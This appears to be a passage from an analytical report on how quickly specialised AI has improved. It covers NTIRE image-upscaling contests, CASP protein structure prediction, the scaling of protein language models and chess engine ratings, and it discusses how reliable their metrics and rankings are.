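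A gain of d decibels multiplies the squared error by 10^(−d/10), so a gain of 3 dB halves the error and 10 dB cuts it to a tenth. Because the organisers average decibels, which are logarithms, these reductions apply to the geometric mean of the errors on the 100 images. Halving an error of 10 on an easy image raises the average PSNR as much as halving an error of 1,000 on a hard one, although the second change removes a hundred times more error.

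### Winning scores since 2023

In the first challenge of the series, the top five teams finished within 0.07 dB of each other, and the winner scored 31.23 dB (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *NTIRE 2023 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)*). A year later, the team XiaomiMM won with 31.94 dB, half a decibel ahead of the next team (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *NTIRE 2024 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)*). The largest gain came in 2025, when the team SamsungAICamera won with 33.46 dB (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)*). The same team won again in 2026 with 33.73 dB (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026*).

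| Year | Winner (dB) | Cut in squared error since the last winner | Fourth place (dB) | Tenth place (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31.23 | – | 31.16 | 30.68 |
| 2024 | 31.94 | 15% | 31.19 | 31.03 |
| 2025 | 33.46 | 30% | 31.19 | 31.03 |
| 2026 | 33.73 | 6% | 31.18 | 31.03 |

Over the three years, the best score rose by 2.50 dB, which cut squared error by 44%. The typical error per pixel fell from about 7 brightness levels to a little over 5. The record rose by an average of 0.83 dB a year, a pace that would halve squared error about every three and a half years, but the gains in 2025 and 2026 were not close to that average. Extrapolating from the 1.52 dB gain of 2025 would have predicted more than five times the gain that followed.

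Measured by the share of errors removed, this progress is slow compared with the best general-purpose results, such as models nearly mastering FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. The comparison is unfair to upscalers, though, because shrinking a photograph permanently removes some of its detail, while a good enough model could solve every problem in the FrontierMath set.

The field is much older than this series. Anwar and colleagues treat SRCNN, published in 2014, as the first successful upscaler built purely from convolutional layers, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the image. Its three layers in turn picked out features from patches of the image, transformed them, and assembled the enlarged picture. EDSR followed in 2017, the year of an earlier NTIRE upscaling contest. It was much deeper and had shortcuts that carried signals past groups of layers, which makes deep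 networks easier to train. SwinIR (2021) and HAT (2023) brought in the transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

The scores from those earlier papers don't belong in the table, because researchers tested the networks on other sets of images, and PSNR depends heavily on the images. Fine foliage, for example, is much harder to restore than a clear sky. So this series can give a rate of progress since 2023, but it can't show whether upscalers improved faster in the decade before.

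### How few teams made the gain

The last two columns of the table hardly change. Fourth place scored 31.16 dB in 2023 and 31.18 dB in 2026, still below the 2024 winning score. Tenth place improved once, between 2023 and 2024, and has stayed at 31.03 dB since. Meanwhile, the number of teams with valid entries rose from 15 to 31.

In 2026 only two teams scored above 33 dB and 18 above 30 dB, according to the results table of Chen and colleagues (the figures in their text are three and 23). The second of the two, at 33.45 dB, took a weighted average of the outputs of two networks that other researchers had released, and did no training of its own. Its results are within half a percent of the 2025 winner's on all eight of the contest's measures, which suggests that the 2025 winner's network has most of the weight in the average. If so, every score above 32 dB in the series comes from the work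 of one team.

The third-placed entry, at 31.98 dB, also blended two public networks without further training. The fourth-placed team trained only a small network that sets how to mix the outputs of two frozen ones at each pixel. Like EDSR's developers, many contestants also run rotated and mirrored copies of an image through the network, reverse those changes in the outputs and average the results. These are sensible ways to place well in a contest, but they yield small gains from existing networks.

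The Samsung team's network combines two parts. One, based on HAT, rebuilds the picture's overall structure, and the other, based on a convolutional network called NAFNet, restores fine local detail. The team trained the network for about 360 hours on a public collection of 85,000 photographs and 2 million images it had gathered itself, and for another 120 hours on DIV2K. In 2026 the team changed the design so that the detail part also receives intermediate results from the structure part.

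The extra images can't fully explain the jump. In 2024 the team SUPSR trained HAT on 25 million selected images and reached only 31.41 dB, about 2 dB less than the Samsung team managed with a tenth of the data. The difference could come from the added detail network, the choice of images, the training schedule or some combination. A contest can't separate these because every team changes them all at once. Accidental copies of the test images among the 2 million could also have contributed. The rules ban training on the original test images, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report mentions a check for copies.

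The record, which this series measures best, has risen by a respectable amount, but a typical strong team has made almost no progress on PSNR since 2024. A forecast based on the record alone is in effect a forecast about one company's camera group. The 2025 result showed that the other teams' flat scores were not a ceiling, though they might have looked like one in 2024.

### Fidelity and realism

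Anwar and colleagues note that PSNR is only loosely related to human perception, so a high score does not guarantee a picture that people like. This is because many different originals could have produced the same small image. Suppose a pixel was equally likely to be black (0) or light grey (100). A network that outputs 50 has a squared error of 2,500 either way. A network that picks one of the two values at random has an error of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, for an average of 5,000. The first network scores 3 dB higher, but its picture shows a flat grey that was never in the scene. Training for PSNR rewards such averaging and so produces faithful but slightly blurred images, whereas training for realism rewards crisp detail that may be invented.

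In 2025 the organisers added a second ranking, the perceptual track, with a score made of six parts:

Score = (1 − LPIPS) + (1 − DISTS) + CLIP-IQA + MANIQA + MUSIQ/100 + (10 − NIQE)/10

The last term in the formula can't fall below zero. Lower values of LPIPS, DISTS and NIQE are better, so the formula reverses their scales. The winning score rose from 4.3472 in 2025 to 4.7853 in 2026, and the table breaks down both totals by term.

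| Part of the score | What it measures | 2025 winner | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − LPIPS | Similarity to the original in a neural network's internal features | 0.789 | 0.851 |
| 1 − DISTS | Similarity to the original in structure and texture | 0.892 | 0.935 |
| CLIP-IQA | How well the image fits a description such as "good photo" | 0.754 | 0.966 |
| MANIQA | Quality as a trained network predicts it | 0.494 | 0.632 |
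| MUSIQ / 100 | Quality as a second trained network predicts it | 0.715 | 0.763 |
| (10 − NIQE) / 10 | Statistical resemblance to natural photographs | 0.704 | 0.638 |

Only the first two parts of the score use the original photograph, so an upscaler could earn most of the available points with an attractive image that shows something different from the original.

Progress on this track was much broader than on PSNR. One ranked team and one unranked team scored above 4.0 in 2025, and nine did in 2026. The fifth-place score rose from 3.64 to 4.29. Scores in a new contest often rise quickly as teams learn what earns a high score, so one year of gains is weak evidence of a lasting rate of improvement.

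In the 2026 results, most of the teams that scored highest for realism were also less faithful to the original images. Of the nine teams above 4.0, eight had a PSNR below 26 dB, at least 5 dB less than the fourth-placed team in the fidelity ranking, so their squared errors were more than three times as large. That may be acceptable for a holiday snapshot, but not for a medical scan or a number plate on a surveillance recording, where an invented detail can mislead someone.

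The ninth team, Samsung's, came first on both tracks, with 33.73 dB and the highest perceptual score. If one set of images earned both results, the team avoided a trade-off that held for every other team. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the team submitted one set or two, so the double win is weak evidence that the trade-off is disappearing.

### Training on the score

Many teams now train their networks directly on the measures used to rank them. The Samsung team added all six perceptual measures to its training objective in 2026 and searched for the best weights. One of them, NIQE, behaved erratically in training, so the team wrote a smoother substitute. The runner-up, VEPG, trained on the other five. The rules allow this, but it makes the score a less reliable guide to quality, because a network can learn the quirks of the measures as well as the properties they are meant to detect.

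About four fifths of the rise in the winning perceptual score came from CLIP-IQA and MANIQA, which are calculated without comparing the upscaled image with the original. The two measures that do make this comparison contributed about a quarter, and NIQE got worse. We would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from tuning to the score, although real improvements in sharpness would raise the same measures.

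More direct evidence comes from HONORAICamera, the team that placed third on the perceptual track. It added a training term to raise its CLIP-IQA result, and reported that the term worked but could also produce false textures and fine-grained artefacts. The team judged the pictures more natural without the term, so in this case a higher score went with a worse image. The organisers rank the entries by formula alone, without human viewers, so the results don't show how much of the 0.44-point rise a person would notice.

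PSNR is harder to exploit in this way because it compares the output, pixel by pixel, with a hidden original. The 2.50 dB gain since 2023 is therefore more trustworthy than the perceptual gain, even though viewers care less about what PSNR measures.

### Large image generators inside small contests

Some of the progress on the perceptual track comes from outside the field. SNUCV, the team that won in 2025, first enlarged each image with a conventional upscaler and then passed it through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The team trained only the upscaler and left the diffusion model unchanged.

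By 2026 contestants were building on larger and more recent image generators. VEPG started from a version of FLUX.2 with 4 billion parameters and adapted it in 8,000 training steps. HONORAICamera started from Z-Image-Turbo. These networks had been trained to produce pictures of almost anything, so they could already generate convincing close-up detail for bark, brick or hair. The contestants adapted them so that their output matched the small image they were given.

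When an entry fine-tunes an image generator, its gains can come from better adaptation or from a better generator, and only better adaptation is specialised progress. This is less of a problem in the fidelity track, where the leading entries still rely on networks made for image restoration, though these networks are also often pre-trained and public. The contest ranks upscalers against one another, so neither track measures how they compare with general-purpose image models such as Google's Nano Banana.

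A companion contest for phones shows how slow the borrowed generators can be. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked entries by 2 to the power of the perceptual score, multiplied by the fifth root of the speed-up over a standard diffusion upscaler on a phone chip, so one extra point of perceptual score was worth a 32-fold gain in speed. Even with that weight on quality, the winner was a compact restoration network that ran 114 times as fast as the standard upscaler. The entry with the highest perceptual score, an adapted diffusion model, ran no faster than the standard upscaler and came fourth.

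### The same quality at a lower cost

NTIRE also runs an efficiency contest, which ranks networks mainly by speed. To hold quality fixed, it requires entries to reach 26.90 dB on one set of images and 26.99 dB on another. Both sets include photographs from a second collection, so these thresholds can't be compared with the 31 to 34 dB of the main contest. Each year the organisers rerun the winner from two years earlier on the same graphics card as the new entries, which gives a fair measure of two years' progress.

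The pairs below come from *The Ninth NTIRE 2024 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), *The Tenth NTIRE 2025 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *The Eleventh NTIRE 2026 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| Winners compared | Time per image (milliseconds) | Billions of operations on a standard input |
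|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2024 | 11.77 to 5.59 | 19.67 to 9.83 |
| 2023 and 2025 | 22.18 to 9.99 | 16.70 to 8.54 |
| 2024 and 2026 | 7.65 to 5.26 | 9.83 to 9.11 |

Times are comparable only within a row. The same 2024 winning network took 5.59 milliseconds on the graphics card used that year and 7.65 on the one used in 2026. The 2023 pair also needs the later rerun, because *NTIRE 2023 Challenge on Efficient Super Resolution* (Li, Zhang and Timofte, 2023) set a different threshold, 29.00 dB on DIV2K images alone.

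The computing required fell by about half in each of the first two pairs, but in the third, time fell by 31% and operations by only 7%. A small part of the first drop may have come from giving up spare quality, since the 2022 winner had 0.08 dB to spare on the second set of images and its successor had 0.02 dB. The later slowdown could mean that the easy savings are gone, or it could reflect weaker competition, since valid entries fell from 43 in 2025 to 15 in 2026.

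The ranking formula also affects the results. In 2026 the organisers raised the weight on running time from 70% to 80%, and the winner used slightly more operations than the 2025 winner. The entry with the fewest operations used 2.68 billion, less than a third as many as the winner, but took nine times as long to run. This is because graphics cards handle some kinds of operation much faster than others.

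Gains in speed have spread to more teams than gains in quality have. At least ten teams beat the older winner's time in 2024, and four of the 14 ranked teams did in 2026. On PSNR, no team outside the top two in 2026 came within 1.7 dB of the record.

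## How fast protein models have improved

Protein structure prediction is probably the best-known success of specialised AI, but it has improved much less steadily than image upscaling. Scores for single proteins rose steeply between 2018 and 2020 and have hardly moved since. Scores for complexes, in which several protein chains bind together, jumped similarly two years later. Predictions for RNA, a related kind of molecule, are still poor.

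A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months. A program that predicts the shape from the sequence can therefore save a lot of work.

### CASP and the GDT_TS score

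Since 1994, researchers have tested such programs every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes the laboratories are about to publish, and release only the sequences. Research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures once they arrive. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge. In 2024, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted over 128,000 predictions to the CASP16 round, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

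A network can't have memorised the answers, because nobody has published them, although it may have trained on the structures of related proteins. This makes CASP more trustworthy than a contest that uses old test images. The drawback is that each round uses new proteins, and some rounds are harder.

The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which looks only at the backbone, the part of the chain that links one amino acid to the next. A program lays the prediction over the measured structure and counts the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within a set distance of its measured position. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and takes the average:

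GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart. If 70% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström of their true positions, 90% within 2, 97% within 4 and 99% within 8, the score is 89. A prediction that put every atom 3 ångströms out of place would score 50. Scores in the middle of the scale therefore depend on getting the overall shape roughly right, while the last ten points depend mostly on fine detail.

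The organisers' chart of progress uses the best prediction that any group submitted for each protein. No single program reaches that level, because different groups do best on different proteins.

### Single proteins from 1994 to 2024

In the early rounds, the assessors mainly wanted to find out whether the methods were useful. Predictors did best when they could use a related protein with a known structure as a template. Without one, they usually had to search a vast number of possible folds for one that looked physically stable, which seldom worked well. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* shows a notable exception from 2004, a prediction that was on average about 1.5 ångströms from the measured structure. But this was a single protein, and typical results without a template stayed poor for years afterwards.

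If two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one is often followed by a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. Programs find these positions by lining up the sequences of related proteins in a multiple sequence alignment.

In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered the first version of AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures. Its network used alignments of related protein sequences to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate step then found a structure that fitted those distances. AlphaFold came first on the proteins that had no similar known structure to use as a template. For the 2020 round, DeepMind built AlphaFold2, which replaced the two steps with one network that outputs the positions of the atoms directly.

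When AlphaFold2 entered the contest, the median GDT_TS of the best predictions passed 90. AlphaFold2 matched the accuracy of experimental methods on 70 of nearly 100 sequences, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the problem of predicting the structure of single proteins largely solved since then.

Other groups caught up quickly. DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code in 2021, and by the 2022 round no group stood out, since most of the best ones used AlphaFold2 in some way. In 2024 the best single entry, Yang-Server, narrowly beat AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer version. Its developers had worked mostly on building better alignments for AlphaFold to use. Yang-Server also runs without human help, whereas for much of CASP's history entries with expert input did better than automatic ones. The spread of AlphaFold2 contrasts with image upscaling,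 where the fourth-placed team has made almost no progress in three years.

The best scores rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 came out during the 2024 round.

### Whether single proteins have reached a ceiling

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that scores stopped rising because predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as the experiments allow.

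Recent gains fit that explanation, because newer methods produce fewer bad predictions but don't improve the good ones much. On the 2024 proteins, public servers running AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 had the same median score, but AlphaFold 3 had the higher average because it failed less often. AlphaFold2 scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold 3 on seven targets, three of them viral proteins.

Flat scores are weak evidence by themselves, as the 2025 jump in image upscaling showed. But for proteins there is also direct evidence that some of the remaining disagreement between predicted and published structures comes from the experiments. In 2024 an assessor compared both kinds of structure with the underlying microscope data and could suggest corrections to three of the published ones.

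The exact ceiling is still uncertain. One way to measure it is to check how closely two independent experiments on the same molecule agree. CASP16 did this in a side test on the water surrounding an RNA molecule, where the agreement between two microscope studies set the highest agreement a prediction could be expected to reach. For single proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues infer the limit from the pattern of scores and call it only likely.

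The ceiling also doesn't apply to every protein. Of the 21 cases in which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three involved proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids, so large proteins still leave room for improvement. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that predictors got the overall fold of every target right but still had trouble with shortened sequences, irregular stretches of the chain, and proteins that change shape when they touch another chain. GDT_TS also ignores the side chains that stick out from the backbone, which matter a great deal for how a drug binds, so it can't show any progress in predicting them.

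For a typical small protein, then, GDT_TS has stopped being a useful measure of progress.

### Complexes, RNA and drug molecules

CASP's other categories are further from any ceiling, and they have progressed at very different speeds.

| Category | Change from 2020 to 2022 | Change from 2022 to 2024 | Level in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Small gain | Almost none | Median GDT_TS above 90 |
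| Protein complexes | Very large gain | Small gain, perhaps from easier targets | Median contact score about 0.8 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | First partial successes | Some further success | Poor on three of eight |
| RNA | Category new in 2022 | None | Poor without a template |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Category new in 2022 | Test sets too different to compare | Median error just over 1 ångström |
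| Molecules with several shapes | Category new in 2022 | No clear gain | One of ten predicted accurately |

For complexes, CASP scores the contacts, which are pairs of amino acids from different chains that touch. False contacts and missed contacts both lower the interface contact score, which is twice the number of correct contacts divided by the sum of predicted and real contacts. If the measured complex has 50 contacts and the program predicts 60, of which 44 are correct, the score is 88/110, or 0.8. Typical scores are now about 0.8. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have no measurement of the highest possible score but think it is probably above 0.8.

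The 2022 leap came from applying AlphaFold's methods to several chains at once, so it was partly a delayed effect of the single-protein breakthrough. An analyst who counted the two as independent would overestimate how often such breakthroughs happen.

Antibodies are the main exception among complexes. An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to bind to an intruder, and many modern drugs are antibodies. The body develops each one within weeks, so an antibody and its target have no long shared history of compensating mutations, which is one of the main clues AlphaFold uses. In 2022 Björn Wallner's group had the best results after making AlphaFold generate a very large number of varied predictions. The best group in 2024 added a traditional program that tries out ways of fitting two molecules together, and used AlphaFold to refine the results. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call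 this performance impressive, but can't tell how much of it was due to the traditional program.

Deep learning has not yet beaten older methods at predicting RNA structure. RNA is a chain of units called bases, and it folds as bases pair up. On 42 targets in 2024, programs found most of the standard pairs but few of the unusual ones. For one typical molecule, even the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs seen in the experiment. The best group combined AlphaFold 3 with a physics-based method. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the main obstacle is a shortage of known RNA structures to train on, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

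Small molecules matter because most pills contain them. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 on this category as a comparison, and it beat every participating group, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Computational chemists usually count an error under 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want an error of no more than 1 ångström. AlphaFold 3 achieved that about half the time. The test was relatively easy, since 189 of the 228 cases involved the same protein, autotaxin, and all the proteins were familiar drug targets.

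Programs were much worse at predicting how strongly a molecule binds. When ranking molecules by binding strength, they achieved a Kendall's τ of 0.42. This statistic is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the groups the measured structures, so better structure prediction alone would probably not have helped.

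Choosing better among existing predictions might raise some scores without any new network. For almost every small-molecule target, at least one group had submitted an accurate prediction, although most individual methods failed often. Someone who ran several programs and could recognise the best answer would do much better than with any one of them. For single proteins, AlphaFold2's estimates of its own accuracy already identify good predictions well. On targets with about 8,000 predictions each, the prediction with the highest estimate scored only about 0.02 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best one available. Estimates for complexes are less reliable.

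### The 2026 round

The organisers designed the latest round, CASP17, around the remaining failures. CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau and lists the categories for 2026: antibodies and other immune complexes, small molecules, RNA and DNA, molecules with several shapes, and difficult proteins, such as very large ones. CASP lists 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic servers.

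The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026, and the first published results are rankings. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and then picks the most promising structure, which is the kind of selection that the 2024 results favoured.

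These rankings don't show how fast the field improved, because some team comes first in every round whether or not predictions get better. The organisers have not yet published their comparison with earlier rounds. Their overview of CASP16 appeared in November 2025, about a year after that round, so a full account of the 2026 round may not appear until late 2027.

Even the full scores will need careful reading, because the organisers asked laboratories specifically for difficult proteins. The average score could therefore fall although the programs had improved. The assessors plan to apply the old criteria where possible, but the targets still won't be comparable. It would be fairer to run the 2024 programs on the 2026 targets, much as the upscaling contest reruns an old winner each year.

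### What companies have claimed since 2024

Some of the largest recent gains are company claims. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that released AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced a successor called IsoDDE. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses. This test groups complexes of proteins and small molecules by how closely they resemble the programs' training data, and the hardest part contains those that resemble it least.

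Isomorphic reports that, on 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes, its model made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, another structure predictor. A high-quality prediction is one that scores above 0.8 on DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a predicted interface matches the measured one.

Such multiples are hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. A rise from 10% to 23% and a rise from 40% to 92% are both increases of 2.3 times, but only the second would come close to solving the problem. Since no program can succeed more than 100% of the time, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on at most 43% of these complexes and Boltz-2 on at most about 5%. The 19.8 figure is so large mainly because Boltz-2 did very badly on this test.

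Isomorphic also claims to predict binding strength better than all other deep-learning methods on three public tests, including the CASP16 task with the weak rankings. It says IsoDDE is sometimes more accurate than physics-based calculations that start from a measured structure, which IsoDDE doesn't need. If that holds up, it is a bigger advance than the structural results, because better structures did not improve predictions of binding strength in the 2024 round.

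Outsiders can check some of this. Isomorphic has published a technical report, and anyone can run AlphaFold 3 on Runs N' Poses to confirm the baseline. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also cite an independent study that found a dramatic drop for this type of method, which supports the view that the older programs do badly on unfamiliar complexes. But Isomorphic didn't release a program that others can run with the announcement, so they can't reproduce IsoDDE's scores, try it on new molecules or check its training data for close relatives of the test cases. Isomorphic also took the CASP16 task more than a year after the contest, when it was no longer a blind test.

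A second company, Geodesic Intelligence, says its model NovaAtom-Lite succeeded on 79% of antibody tests, against 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*. That is 1.7 times as many, but this multiple is not comparable with Isomorphic's. AlphaFold 3 can have scored at most 43% on Isomorphic's test, so the two tests must have used different complexes or different standards of success. Geodesic has made its model available, so others can at least repeat its test.

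Real progress on antibodies since 2024 is fairly likely, because two companies claim large gains on this same weak point. The size of that progress is uncertain, because each company chose how to report its own results.

### Protein language models and the limits of size

Protein language models, which learn by filling gaps in sequences, have a different record. Some help predict protein structures. Biologists also use these models to predict fitness, meaning how well a protein works after a mutation, which helps them identify disease-causing mutations and design better enzymes.

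The usual method compares two probabilities. The model estimates how likely the original amino acid is at some position, and how likely the mutant one is, given the rest of the chain:

score = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative one suggests damage. The method assumes that evolution has removed most harmful variants, so an amino acid to which a model of natural sequences gives a low probability is probably harmful. Training requires no laboratory measurements of mutations.

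ProteinGym, the standard benchmark, collects experiments in which laboratories made many mutants of a protein and measured each one. A model's score is the correlation between its ranking of the mutants and the measured ranking.

Larger language models usually do better on text, but protein language models improve on ProteinGym only up to a certain size and then get worse. Hou, Liu and colleagues list three families of models with this pattern in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2026).

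| Family | Better sizes (parameters) | Larger sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

Hou and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. A larger model is better at filling gaps, so it gives the original amino acids higher probabilities. Suppose nearly all mutations at one position of a protein are harmful, while almost any mutation at another is harmless. A medium-sized model might give the original amino acid a probability of 95% at the first position and 15% at the second. If it divides the remainder equally among the other 19 amino acids, mutations score −5.9 at the first position and −1.2 at the second, which correctly reflects the large difference between them. A very large model that has nearly memorised the protein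 might give 99.9% and 99.8%. The scores are then −9.9 and −9.2, so both positions look about equally critical, and their order depends on a tiny difference that may be accidental.

Very small models fail in the opposite way. A model that had learned nothing would give each of the 20 amino acids a probability of 5%, so every mutation would score zero.

Both failures occur with PTEN, a well-studied human protein that helps prevent cancer. About a fifth of its mutations are harmful in experiments. The ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced that split between harmful and harmless mutations, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth. The smallest model (8 million parameters) scored most mutations near zero, while the largest (15 billion) scored most of them strongly negative. Both had correlations below 0.3.

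Across 154 experiments, ESM2 models predicted fitness best when they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30%. For proteins in that range, all sizes of ESM2 did about equally well. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it suggests that size does harm only by pushing proteins out of that range. However, Hou and colleagues analysed existing models and could not vary the training data separately, so this was not a controlled experiment.

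Chance also affects these probabilities. Hou and colleagues compared five models that were identical except for the random numbers used in training. For about 10% of proteins, the probability assigned to the sequence differed noticeably between models. In the most extreme case, the typical probability for the same protein was about 33% in one model and 10% in another.

Simpler models that learn from a single family of related proteins don't have this problem. One of them, EVE, was better than the largest ESM2 model at finding the sensitive positions. Among the tenth of positions where EVE was most confident of the original amino acid, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful. The average for ESM2's own most confident tenth was 9.0, so the narrower of two specialised protein models can still be the better one.

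Larger protein models keep getting better at filling gaps and modelling structure, so this doesn't prove that size has stopped helping in general. In tests on ProGen3, larger models also tended to predict fitness better after fine-tuning on measured mutations, since a fine-tuned model doesn't have to derive its answer from the two probabilities. The largest models may well contain the useful knowledge in a form that the simple formula doesn't bring out. Without measurements to train on, however, a 15-billion-parameter model costs more to run than a 650-million-parameter one and gives worse answers.

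Developers are pursuing both size and better design. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a protein language model, a structure predictor and a map of 6.8 billion proteins. PoET-2 relies on design rather than size. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* claims that PoET-2, with only 182 million parameters, outperforms models many times larger. If that is right, progress in predicting fitness now depends more on new ideas than on bigger training runs, so it is harder to extrapolate than progress that follows from spending.

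### Where the leaps came from

How fast protein prediction has improved depends almost entirely on the years and the task. Structure prediction for single proteins improved faster than almost anything else in AI between 2018 and 2020, then hardly improved between 2020 and 2024. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) calls AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to that time. Because AlphaFold is so famous, it is a poor sample of specialised AI.

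The leaps came, however, where models had both a large stock of known structures for training and the evolutionary clue from alignments. Single proteins had both, and most complexes had enough of both for AlphaFold's methods to carry over within two years. Antibodies lack the evolutionary clue, and RNA has too few known structures. General-purpose systems also depend on such information. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

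If data is the main obstacle, predictions for small molecules bound to proteins should improve well before predictions for RNA. A British project called OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and small molecules within five years, while the world's main public archive of structures gained just 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. RNA predictions could still catch up sooner if researchers can train networks on the networks' own most reliable predictions, a method that has worked in other fields but can reinforce a network's mistakes.

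## Chess engines, weather models and self-driving cars

Most of the recent gains in image upscaling and protein prediction came from one or two leaps. Chess engines and weather forecasts have records going back decades and have improved far more evenly. Self-driving cars have a shorter, rougher record, and their most important measure is how often something goes badly wrong.

### Chess ratings over six decades

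Chess engines have gained roughly 40 to 50 Elo points a year for as long as they have been rated. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports an average gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports about 50 a year over the four decades before the study. Other periods and methods give similar figures.

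| Period | Points a year | Includes gains from faster computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 2019 | 38 | Yes |
| 1985 to 2007 | 50 | In part |
| 2006 to 2020 | 47 | In part |
| 2013 to 2021 | 47 | No |
| 2023 to 2024 | 39 | No |

The second and third rows use ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which changes its test computers only occasionally. The last two rows compare versions of Stockfish, a free engine that has won most of the recent championships. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Stockfish 17 came out 14 months after Stockfish 16 and was about 46 points stronger.

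AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows that the largest irregularity came in 2008, when the top Swedish rating rose by about four years' worth of normal progress at once. Part of the rise came from new test computers, which added about 120 points to the average program's rating. But Grace found that two other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their computers. An unusually strong engine, Rybka 3, had just come out, so some of the gain was real.

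Grace saw no progress in chess engines between 2008 and 2013, but over the next eight years Stockfish alone gained 379 points on one of the rating lists she used.

### Hardware and software

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 242-point gain in chess engines' ratings, and that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in those ratings. The 88% probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and chess software both improved almost every year, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes simultaneous software gains to hardware. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers' experiments prove that more computing power improves results. Those experiments establish that hardware helps, but not how much of the historical gain it caused.

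Tests on equal hardware better separate software gains from hardware gains. Grace compared versions of Rybka on the same machine and found a gain of about 200 rating points since 2006. She judged that hardware had caused roughly half of all progress in computer chess, but called the estimates very noisy.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about eight times faster in that period. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, so better software contributed more than better hardware. Measured in doublings of computing power, hardware contributed three of the eight doublings and software five.

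The post itself attributes 30 to 50% of the improvement to hardware. It divides the 189 points that the old engine gained from an eightfold speed-up by the gap between the two versions, which was 631 points when they played each other and 379 on a public rating list. The 50% figure is too high because the public list compares engines on equal hardware, so the 379 points measure software alone. Adding the 189 points from hardware gives a total of 568, and hardware's share of that is a third.

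### What neural networks added

Until the late 2010s, chess engines judged positions with rules that people had written, such as how much a knight is worth compared with a bishop. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a large neural network that had learned by playing against itself. Few chess players could run such a network themselves, because it needs a powerful graphics card.

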